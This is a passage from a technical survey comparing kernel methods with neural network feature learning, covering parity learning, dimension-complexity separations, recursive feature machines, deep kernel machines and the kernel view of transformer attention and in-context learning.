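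This is feasible for a parity of three bits. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks learn sparse parities. The number of steps grows roughly as the number of input bits raised to a power proportional to the size of the parity. The error stays near 50% for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the weights on the relevant bits have been growing throughout. For a parity of 25 of the 50 bits, there are about 126 trillion candidates, and the signal is about one ten-millionth of the slope, so gradient descent has almost nothing to follow. Gaussian elimination, the method of solving linear equations taught in school, still learns such a parity easily from noise-free examples.

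The task becomes much easier if the input bits are biased, as *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) points out. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 75%, so that its average is 0.5. Each of the three relevant bits then has a covariance of 0.5² − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.19 with the label, while each irrelevant bit has a covariance of zero. With a thousand examples, the random error in each estimated covariance is only about 0.03, so the first gradient step can pick out the relevant bits, leaving a problem with three bits instead of 50.

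The bias also helps a kernel method, because the label now has a linear part that it can learn, but this gives it only a modest advantage over guessing. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least slightly better than chance. That advantage may be tiny, so a weak signal in the initial features can be enough for a network to find better ones.

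### Does the gap need a special input distribution?

The examples so far depend on how the inputs are distributed. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (2026), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether this dependence is necessary. If a neural network can learn every function in some class under every input distribution, does a linear model with a manageable number of fixed features also suffice for that class?

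To make this precise, they use dimension complexity. The dimension complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number p for which some fixed map φ turns each input into p features, such that every function h in the class has weights w with

h(x) = sign(w·φ(x)) for every input x

The map must be the same for the whole class, and only w may depend on h. The question is whether the time needed to train a network must be at least about the dimension complexity of what it learns. The question is limited to natural networks and training methods because the answer would otherwise be trivial. A specially designed network can learn the parities on d bits by imitating Gaussian elimination, even though their dimension complexity is exponential in d.

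Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, first answered a version of the question for statistical-query algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data. The functions in Patel's class take m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits (for m = 10, ten blocks of 100). Each block has its own AND condition, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and the function is true if at least one block meets its condition.

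The dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. The proof puts the signs of the answers in a table with one row for each function and one column for each input. If p features were enough, the numbers w·φ(x) would form a matrix of rank at most p with the same signs. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov had already proved that any matrix with the signs of such a table has rank exponential in m.

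To learn a function from the class, Patel starts with a predictor that is only slightly better than chance. If the true and false answers are about equally common, at least one of the m blocks must meet its condition on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs, and the function is true on all of those inputs. Predicting true exactly when that block meets its condition is therefore right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m), or 52% for ten blocks. Boosting, a standard technique, then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one.

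The difficult step is finding an AND condition that agrees with the labels about as often as possible when no single condition explains them all. For N bits, the best earlier method took time of about 2^(N^(1/2)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Each block has N = m² bits, so this is about 2^m, which is no clear improvement on the dimension complexity. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, reduced the exponent from N^(1/2) to N^(1/3), which lowers the time to about 2^(m^(2/3)), far below 2^(cm) when m is large.

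Patel's algorithm does not train a neural network. In October 2026, Barzilai, in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that gradient-based training of a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class, again under every input distribution. Each hidden unit receives the bits of one block together with their negations, and training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes a single step of signSGD, which uses only the sign of each slope, so a weight either changes by 1 or stays as it was. While computing this step, the algorithm adds random noise to each hidden unit's bias, separately for every example.
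2. The algorithm then freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by stochastic gradient descent. This is a convex problem, as for an ordinary linear model.

The noise occasionally switches a hidden unit on for just a few examples with the label "true" and off for all the others, so the unit's gradient depends only on those few. Suppose that a block has four bits, its condition is "bits 1 and 2 are on", and the few examples have the bits 1101 and 1110 in that block. The gradient step adds 1 to the weight of every statement that is true in at least one of them: "bit 1 is on", "bit 2 is on", and all four statements about bits 3 and 4. Only "bit 1 is off" and "bit 2 is off" are false in both, so their weights stay the same. On any new example, the unit's input is now a constant minus the number of parts of the condition that the block violates, plus a small random term.

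The second stage combines many such counters, with different biases, into a function close to 1 when a block has no violations and close to 0 otherwise. Summing these functions over the blocks gives the right answer for most inputs. A hidden unit is useful only if the noise is right for every example in the batch. Such units are extremely rare, so the network has to be very wide.

Barzilai bounds the number of weights times the number of examples, which also bounds the training time up to a constant factor:

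- training the network to an error of at most ε: exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))
- dimension complexity of the class: at least 2^(Ω(m))

Here O and Ω hide constant factors. For large m, the second quantity exceeds every fixed power of the first. Training time therefore doesn't have to grow in proportion to dimension complexity, and the advantage of learned features doesn't require a special input distribution.

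The theorem concerns extremely large problems. If all the hidden constants were 1 and the permitted error were 10%, the bound on training time would drop below the bound on dimension complexity only at about m = 300 million, where the inputs would have more than 10²⁵ bits. The true constants could make this threshold much higher or lower, but the result does not predict a gap on any dataset that people use.

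Barzilai's algorithm also differs from ordinary training in that the network's connections already reflect the division into blocks, the hidden layer takes only one step, and that step relies on added noise. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) formally state a narrower version of the open question, which is whether, for a fully connected ReLU network trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, the dimension complexity is always at most a constant times the number of weights times the number of steps. Their AI research system proved only restricted cases, and Barzilai's theorem does not cover this version. Barzilai names ordinary stochastic gradient descent without added noise as the natural next problem.

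Barzilai's comparison also holds the fixed features to a stricter standard than the network. The network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, while the fixed features must represent every function in the class without error. Karchmer and Malach prove that if mini-batch gradient descent can learn a class under every input distribution, then random features can closely approximate most functions in the class. For a fixed gradient precision, the number of features required is polynomial in the number of weights and training steps. Their proof uses statistical queries, so a similar bound should hold for most functions in Patel's class. Fixed features would then fail only on a minority of the functions, or when the task allows no errors.

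### When the gap shrinks

Real data is rarely spread evenly in all directions, and this can help kernels. In Karkada and colleagues' formula, the eigenvalue for a cubic function of one direction is proportional to the cube of that direction's share of the variance. In the example with 100 directions, each direction had 1% of the variance, which gives 0.01³, or one millionth. If the relevant direction instead has half of the variance, the result is 0.5³ = 0.125, which is 125,000 times larger. The kernel then favours the correct direction before it is fitted to any labels, and it needs far fewer examples to learn the cubic function.

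Ghorbani and colleagues proved in 2020 that kernel methods can approach the accuracy of networks when the inputs vary most along the directions that determine the label. Networks keep a large lead when most of the variation is in irrelevant directions. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the fine detail of the images, which increases the variation in directions that matter little for recognising clothes. The accuracy of the kernel methods fell much more than that of the networks.

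Photographs vary most in their coarse patterns of light and dark, which also carry much of the information about the subject. Karkada and colleagues found that their formula described kernels well on CIFAR-5m, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet. Fully connected networks trained outside the kernel regime also learned polynomial functions of CIFAR-5m images in the order the formula predicts for kernels. Feature learning can therefore speed up learning without changing which functions are easiest to learn.

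The gap also shrinks when the target is simple enough for the kernel. A kernel method needs on the order of 100 examples to learn a linear target in 100 dimensions, so a network has little room to improve on it. Bhandarkar and Hanin studied this case with deep linear networks, comparing kernel ridge regression before and after one step of feature learning. The step only multiplies the predictions by a constant of at least 1, which partly undoes the shrinkage caused by the ridge penalty. With evenly spread inputs, it gives no improvement over a well-chosen penalty. It helps when the data has one high-variance direction that is also related to the target and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

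Structure in the data can therefore help both kernel methods and trained networks. It helps a kernel method when the relevant directions already have high variance. When they don't, rescaling the inputs would help it in the same way, but the method would need some way to find those directions from the labels.

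## Can a kernel method learn its own features?

Multiple kernel learning, which dates from the early 2000s, was an early way to adapt a kernel to the labels. It starts with several kernels and learns the weight βⱼ of each one in the sum k = Σⱼ βⱼkⱼ. In 2004 Gert Lanckriet and colleagues showed how to find the weights by convex optimisation. But the method can only combine kernels it is given.

Deep kernel learning, introduced in the mid-2010s, passes the input through a neural network and applies a standard kernel to the network's output. This resembles the SVM that LeCun's group trained on the last layer of a convolutional network, except that training adjusts the network and the kernel together. The model learns features only because it includes a neural network.

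### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced a kernel method that learns features without a network, the recursive feature machine (RFM). The journal Science published a version of the work in 2024. An RFM measures distance with a matrix M that has one row and one column for each input coordinate:

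distance² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel predictor f to the training data, using the current M.
2. Compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at every training example, which lists the slopes of f along each coordinate, and average the matrices ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
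3. Replace M with the AGOP or a power of it, often the square root.

For any unit vector z, zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average squared slope of f along z. The new distance therefore gives more weight to directions along which the predictions change a lot. Statisticians had long used average gradients to find relevant directions.

We can work through one round by hand on the four points (±1, ±1), each labelled with its first coordinate. We fit the labels exactly with a Gaussian kernel of width 2. The second coordinate doesn't affect the labels, but it does affect the predictions, because a sum of Gaussians falls towards zero away from the training examples in every direction. At each of the four points, the slope of the fitted function f is 0.77 along the first coordinate and either 0.19 or −0.19 along the second. The AGOP therefore has 0.59 and 0.04 on its diagonal. Its other entries are zero because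 the positive and negative products of the two slopes cancel.

Using this matrix as M gives the first coordinate about 17 times as much weight as the second. At the new point (1, 3), where the right answer is 1, the original predictor gives 0.46 and the refitted one 0.97. After a second round, the first coordinate has more than 9,000 times the weight of the second.

The first fit doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. In the earlier example with 100 directions, the kernel method missed the cubic part of the target, but the linear part it learned depends on the same direction, so its slope already points along that direction. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a result of this kind for targets that depend on a few directions. The first fit captures mainly the simple part of the target, its AGOP identifies the relevant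 directions, and one update amplifies them while leaving the others almost unchanged. For a linear version of the RFM, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues prove in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) that with n examples in d dimensions, the learned matrix stays within about √(d/n) of its ideal value in every round.

RFMs can also learn sparse parities. In *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues trained an RFM on 5,000 examples of a product of three bits out of 50. A fixed kernel that treats all bits alike could capture only about a quarter of the label's variance from that many examples. The RFM learned the function, and its matrix concentrated on the three relevant bits. For products of four bits they used 50,000 examples, so longer products may need far more data even with feature learning.

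### Do networks learn features in the same way?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed the RFM to imitate what they think neural networks do. For a layer with weight matrix W, the matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. Their neural feature ansatz (educated guess) is that, in any layer of a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the network's output with respect to that layer's input, or to a power of the AGOP.

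To test this, they trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In this experiment, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices. Both choices remove random variation that would otherwise lower the correlation. In four tasks using photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was above 0.97. Across 12 face tasks, the most important direction in an RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the corresponding direction in a network's first layer.

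They also proved the ansatz in special cases, such as training one layer on a single example. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved it for networks of L layers without activation functions, with a power of 1/L, if the layers start out balanced in size. But they found a simple ReLU network for which no power works. The network computes max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), so W is the identity matrix and WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, both slopes equal 1 for a quarter of them, which puts 1/4 off the diagonal of the AGOP. The ansatz is therefore not an exact law, but it holds approximately in this example, since the square root of the AGOP has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with WᵀW.

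Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an exact alternative, the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT). Suppose that training includes weight decay of strength λ and has reached a point where the slope of the total loss is zero. If hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ℓᵢ is the loss on that example, then

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Whᵢ)) hᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ) hᵢᵀ

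For the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, the right-hand side had a correlation of 0.999 with WᵀW, compared with 0.909 for the square root of the AGOP. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.896 and 0.722.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every training example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0), where only x₁ and x₂ affect the output. The AGOP is an average over the examples, so it emphasises x₁ and x₂. The network needs much larger weights for x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient 50 times as large. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.07 for the AGOP and 0.994 for FACT.

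FACT is more accurate partly because it is a weaker claim. The equation holds wherever training with weight decay converges, whether or not the network has learned good features, so a high correlation is mainly evidence that training has converged. The correlation is low during most of training. The ansatz is less exact, but it gives a rule that can guide learning from the start. In an RFM, the choice makes little difference. Across 120 small datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with FACT and 85.1% with the original AGOP.

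### Tabular data

RFMs have done best on tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, such as age or price. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested them on 121 classification datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM with a Laplace kernel | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel, no feature learning | 83.8% |
| NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Gaussian SVM | 81.8% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

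The RFM beat the neural network by six percentage points, but the Laplace kernel, which learns no features, also beat the network by more than four. Training took 40 minutes for the RFMs and five hours for the networks.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses two weaknesses of RFMs. An RFM must solve a large kernel problem in every round, and it uses the same matrix M for all inputs. Suppose x₁, x₃ and x₅ determine the answer when x₀ is positive, and x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ determine it otherwise. An ordinary RFM gives weight to all seven coordinates everywhere. The new method first fits a rough model, finds the direction in which its predictions change most, and splits the data in half along that direction. It keeps splitting until each group has at most about 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group. In this example, it splits on x₀ and then finds the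 right three coordinates on each side.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with 31 other methods on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. These included tuned neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and has long been the standard choice for tabular data. xRFM had the lowest error on the 100 regression datasets and came third on the 200 classification datasets. On 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 examples each, it was first for regression and second for classification.

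xRFM did not lead for long. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a transformer trained in advance on other tables. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, a version that uses extra computation for each prediction beat every model outside its own family, including xRFM, by more than 200 Elo points. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, corresponds to winning about 76% of head-to-head comparisons. The developers of both methods ran their own comparisons. TabPFN-3's training on other tables also gives it an advantage that has little to do with kernels, since an RFM starts from nothing on each new table.

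### Grokking without a neural network

Some neural networks fit their training data quickly but predict no better than chance on new examples until much later, when their accuracy rises sharply. Researchers call this grokking. A standard example is addition modulo 61, which works like addition on a clock with 61 hours. There are 3,721 pairs of numbers, and the model trains on half of them. It receives each number as a list of 60 zeros and a single 1, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

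In 2024 Neil Mallinar and colleagues showed that RFMs also grok such problems. The kernel predictor fits the training pairs exactly in the first round, but test accuracy takes many rounds to rise from near chance to 100%. Over those rounds, M develops blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the one before, reflecting the circular order of the numbers. Grokking therefore doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. In these experiments, it comes from gradual improvement in the features, which doesn't affect training accuracy because that is already perfect.

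In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) found training sets on which an RFM never groks. An RFM trained on every pair of different numbers had 0% accuracy on the 61 pairs of equal numbers, such as (4, 4). Removing a single random pair from the training set raised the accuracy of an RFM with a Gaussian kernel to 98%. With a quadratic kernel, accuracy rose more slowly, to 62% after they removed 100 pairs and 91% after 200.

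Symmetry explains the pattern. In the full training set, every pair appears with its mirror image, such as (3, 8) with (8, 3), while each test pair is its own mirror image. Tomàs and colleagues found that when an RFM's features encode only some of a problem's symmetries, it generalises only to examples which those symmetries connect to the training data. Swapping the numbers in a training pair never produces a test pair such as (4, 4). Removing one pair breaks the mirror symmetry of the training set. Removing pairs together with their mirror images preserved it, and accuracy stayed near zero. A random half of the data almost never has such a symmetry, so this failure should be rare in practice.

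Wrong labels are a more practical problem. In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) compared RFMs with networks on modular arithmetic after corrupting some of the training labels. The networks' accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' accuracy fell quickly. With 32% of the labels wrong, the gap was 68 percentage points. RFMs also did much worse when the training set repeated some pairs.

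To find the cause, Pasternak took the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong labels and fitted an ordinary Laplace kernel to them. This predictor was almost perfect at every noise level and beat the network. The kernel could therefore work well despite wrong labels if it had good features, but the AGOP did not produce them. One likely reason is that an RFM fits the wrong labels almost exactly, so its slopes near those examples distort the average.

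Pasternak's modified method, K-Inverse-RFM, multiplies the labels by the inverse of the kernel matrix before each fit, averages M over several rounds and uses a ridge penalty 1,000 times as large as the ordinary RFM's. On average it closed 64% of the gap. But a stronger penalty alone should help with wrong labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from transforming the labels.

### What reweighting the inputs cannot do

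An RFM applies one linear transformation to its inputs and then uses a fixed kernel. This helps only when some directions matter more than others. On the four corners of the XOR problem, the predictor's slopes are equally large along both coordinates, and the AGOP is a multiple of the identity matrix. Updating M then changes only the kernel's overall width. The same happens for the parity of all d bits. It also happens for a function of the distance from the origin, like the one in Eldan and Shamir's depth separation, if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions.

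RFMs have a similar difficulty with photographs. If an object can appear anywhere in the image, every pixel is about equally important on average, and no fixed set of pixel weights will make a kernel treat a shifted copy of the object as similar to the original. An RFM lacks the convolutions that image networks use to handle such shifts, and it learns only the equivalent of a first layer.

### Deep kernel machines

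Deep kernel machines adapt a kernel at several layers. They build on the kernels of infinitely wide networks, in which a fixed formula K turns each layer's kernel matrix into the next one. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, treat the matrices G₁, …, G_L themselves as adjustable parameters and choose them to maximise

log P(Y | G_L) − Σₗ νₗ KL(N(0, Gₗ) ‖ N(0, K(Gₗ₋₁)))

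The first term is larger when a Gaussian process with the final matrix G_L assigns a high probability to the training labels Y. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. This term penalises each matrix for departing from the value the formula would give. If the weights νₗ are very large, the matrices can't depart from those values and the model is an ordinary infinite network with a fixed kernel. With smaller weights, the labels influence every layer.

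A full matrix for CIFAR-10 would need a row for every pixel of every training image, or about 51 million in total. Milsom and colleagues instead learn a small set of artificial examples for each layer and predict the remaining entries from them. Their first convolutional version classified 92.7% of the test images correctly after about 77 hours of GPU time.

Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, raised this to 94.5%. They added random noise to the learned matrices during training to reduce overfitting, much as dropout does in a network. They also used faster, less precise arithmetic, which allowed longer training. The table compares their results with those of a neural network of the same design. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 categories.

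| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed kernel (Myrtle) | 91.2% | not reported |
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.7% | 72.1% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Network, trained with Adam | 94.6% | 74.1% |
| Network, trained with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay | 95.4% | 79.4% |

The 2024 figure still appears to be the CIFAR-10 record for a kernel method. The deep kernel machine matched the network when the network was trained with Adam, but with a better training method the network moved ahead, by four percentage points on CIFAR-100. The deep kernel machine also took almost six times as long for each pass through the data. The best networks are well ahead of all these models. Google's Vision Transformer reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 in 2020, after pretraining on about 300 million other images.

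Milsom and colleagues see the improvement over fixed kernels as evidence that those kernels perform worse because they don't learn features. This is plausible, but their model also has a different architecture from the Myrtle kernel. A cleaner test would compare the same deep kernel machine with its matrices free and with its matrices fixed.

### Are these still kernel methods?

Researchers classify these methods differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes RFMs as a new family of kernel machines, while *TabPFN-3* lists xRFM among "newer deep-learning models". M is fixed within each round, so within a round an RFM is an ordinary kernel method with a convex training problem. But M depends on the labels, and the procedure as a whole is not convex.

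An RFM keeps one practical advantage of the SVM. With an exact solver, it gives the same result each time, because it starts from the identity matrix and computes every step from a formula. Deep kernel machines lack this advantage because they train by gradient steps from a random start. When Milsom and colleagues trained them without the added noise, two of the four runs stopped because of numerical errors.

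In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025) use the kernel k(Bx, Bx′), where the matrix B reduces the input to a few directions, and minimise the usual loss over both B and the predictor. For a fixed B, this is kernel ridge regression, which has a single best solution, but the search for B is non-convex and can have many local minima. In one experiment, an algorithm that solved the kernel problem exactly after each change to B got stuck, while another that took small steps in both B and the predictor escaped. Huang and colleagues therefore tried ten random matrices for B and started from the one that did best on held-out data.

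RFMs have no known objective that the repeated rounds minimise. Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer a partial answer. For kernels that depend on inner products, they show that the AGOP update resembles one based on FACT, which settles only where the kernel method's loss plus a penalty on the size of the transformation has zero slope.

Because their method has an objective, Huang and colleagues can prove a bound on how much data it needs. For a function of 50 inputs that has three derivatives and no further structure, even the best method may need about 650 times as many examples to halve its error. If the function depends on only three directions, then by their bound the method needs little more than four times as many, under the most favourable assumptions. However, the bound applies to the best possible B, and their algorithms are only guaranteed to approach a point where the objective's slope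 is zero, which may not be the best one.

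## How are transformers related to kernel methods?

Transformers, the deep networks behind today's large language models, contain a step that closely resembles a kernel predictor. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. In every layer, an operation called attention combines information across tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For each token, it then compares the query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

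### Attention as a kernel smoother

For a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, the output of attention is

Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the number of coordinates in each key. Suppose that q = (2, 0), that the two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that their values are 10 and 20. The exponentials are 4.11 and 1, so the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, and the output is 12.0.

In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this formula is a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging known answers, with more weight on those whose inputs are more similar to the new input. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces the idea to regression methods that Nadaraya and Watson published in 1964, the same year as the potential function method that inspired the SVM's kernels. If all the keys have the same length, attention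 is exactly a smoother with a Gaussian kernel, because q·k equals (‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − ‖q − k‖²)/2, and the first two terms contribute factors that are the same for every key and cancel when we divide by the sum.

Attention still differs from the kernel methods described so far because it compares a token with other tokens in the same text, not with training examples. It also learns its similarity function, because training adjusts the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Those two matrices are different, so the similarity need not be symmetric. For example, a pronoun can give a high weight to the name it refers to even if the name gives the pronoun a low weight. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) shows that attention can learn any asymmetric similarity function, including ones that violate the positivity condition for a kernel.

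Tsai and colleagues tested how much the asymmetry matters by training transformers whose queries and keys shared one matrix, which makes the similarity a valid kernel. The table gives German-to-English translation quality (BLEU, higher is better) and the error in predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better).

| Similarity | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared matrix | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
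|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Sharing the matrix made little difference, at least in these fairly small models. A plain inner product failed to train, probably because it can be negative and a smoother needs non-negative weights. The Gaussian version with a shared matrix W measures distance the same way as a recursive feature machine, with M = WWᵀ, but learns W by backpropagation.

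### Linear attention

Softmax attention, the standard version with exponentials, compares every query with every key. A text of 100,000 tokens has ten billion such pairs, so attention has the same difficulty with long texts as exact kernel regression has with large datasets. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, solved it in a similar way, with explicit features. They replaced the exponential with an inner product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a feature map with positive outputs. The query's features then come out of both sums:

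φ(q)ᵀ(Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ) / φ(q)ᵀ(Σⱼ φ(kⱼ))

The sums in brackets don't depend on the query, so the model can compute them once and use them for every token. With 100,000 tokens and vectors of 128 numbers, this reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of roughly 780. When the model generates text, it only has to add each new token's contribution to the two sums, whereas softmax attention has to keep every earlier key and value. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported similar quality on image generation and speech recognition, and up to 4,000 times the speed when generating very long sequences.

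Their feature map adds 1 to each positive coordinate and replaces each negative coordinate x with eˣ. In the two-key example, φ(q) = (3, 1), and the keys become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The similarities are 7 and 5, so the output is 14.2, compared with 12.0 for softmax attention and 15 for a plain average. This feature map gives the two keys much more similar weights than the exponential does.

No finite list of features reproduces the exponential exactly, but random features can approximate it. The cosine features of Rahimi and Recht work badly here because they can produce negative weights, especially where the true weight is close to zero. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, found that this either stopped training or led to poor models. They instead used features of the form

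exp(ω·x − ‖x‖²/2)

where ω is a random vector drawn from a standard normal distribution. These features are always positive, and the product of the features of x and y averages to exactly exp(x·y).

The approximation is good for small weights and poor for large ones. With m independent features, the relative variance is (exp(‖x + y‖²) − 1)/m, which follows from the error formula that Choromanski and colleagues derive. For two identical vectors of squared length 2, the true value is e², or 7.4, and estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 298,000 features, which is more than the number of tokens in most texts. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) also points out that random features blur attention when it concentrates on a few tokens.

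By 2025, some large language models combined linear and softmax attention. MiniMax-01 used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear used it in three of every four. The remaining layers kept softmax attention or a close variant. MiniMax later returned to softmax attention in every layer for its M2 model. The linear layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear also changed the update rule. They add to the running sum a correction proportional to the difference between the new value and what the sum already gives for that key, rather than the new value itself. This is a step of gradient descent on a squared error, so these layers fit a regression from keys to values as they process the text.

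### In-context learning as kernel regression

In in-context learning, a trained transformer picks up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Given several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new x, it predicts the new y. A single attention layer could do this by smoothing, but smoothing is less accurate than kernel regression when the data has little noise. If two examples have y values of 1 and 0 and a kernel value of 0.5 between them, a smoother predicts 1/1.5 = 0.67 at the first example, while kernel regression without a penalty predicts 1.

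Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, showed how repeated smoothing can close this gap. Kernel ridge regression needs coefficients w that solve (K + λI)w = y, where λ now includes the factor n from the earlier formula. Richardson iteration starts from w = 0 and repeatedly corrects the remaining error:

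w → w + ηD⁻¹(y − (K + λI)w)

Here η is a step size and D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of K. Softmax attention divides each row of K by its sum, so an attention layer can compute D⁻¹Kw by using the current coefficients as its values. The small network after it does the remaining arithmetic on each token separately. In the two-point example, with η = 1 and no penalty, the predictions at the first point are 0.67, 0.78 and 0.85 after one, two and three steps, and they continue towards 1.

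Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out this procedure to within an error proportional to ε. The number of layers grows as log(1/ε) if the penalty λ grows in proportion to the number of examples. With a fixed λ, their bound on the number of layers also grows with the number of examples. They construct the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce them.

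They therefore also trained 12-layer transformers on random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, with up to 40 examples per function. They read out a prediction after each layer and found that it moved closer to exact kernel regression as depth increased. Longer lists of examples needed more layers, as the theory suggests. The predictions matched regression with an arc-cosine kernel much less closely.

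The final match is unsurprising because kernel ridge regression with the right kernel and penalty is the best possible predictor for this data, so any well-trained model should come close to it. The gradual improvement across layers is better evidence of an iterative method, but it doesn't identify which one. Yan and colleagues compared the layers with five standard solvers, and the later layers resembled all five about equally.

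### When fixed features do better in context

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared fixed and learned features using two simplified models, each with one layer of attention and no softmax. The answer in every task is the same nonlinear function of a·x, where x is the input, but the direction a changes between tasks. The kernel learner applies a fixed nonlinear feature map to every input and then trains attention on the result. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then passes the output through a trained nonlinear function.

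In one experiment, the inputs had 32 coordinates, each prompt contained 1,024 examples, and all the training prompts came from a pool of 24 tasks. The table shows the squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Test tasks | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | from the pool | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.675 | 0.421 |
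| 1,200,000 | from the pool | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.657 | 0.354 |

With enough training, the kernel learner did better than the feature learner on tasks it had already seen. Its feature map produces 559 numbers per input, so its attention matrix has about 312,000 adjustable entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner. This lets it fit the 24 training tasks more closely. But 24 directions cover most of a 32-dimensional space and only a small part of a 559-dimensional one, which probably explains its large error on new tasks. According to the theory, the kernel learner's advantage on seen tasks disappears as the pool of tasks grows.

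Most of that theory relies on the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives correct answers but isn't rigorous. But Gu and colleagues prove how many examples each prompt must contain when training prompts and tasks are unlimited. With d input coordinates, the kernel learner needs on the order of dᵏ examples to recover the degree-k part of the function, much as an ordinary kernel method does. The feature learner needs only about d for all the parts together, provided the function has a linear part. However, its output function is tuned to prompts of the training length, so its error can rise when prompts get longer, while extra examples always help the kernel learner.

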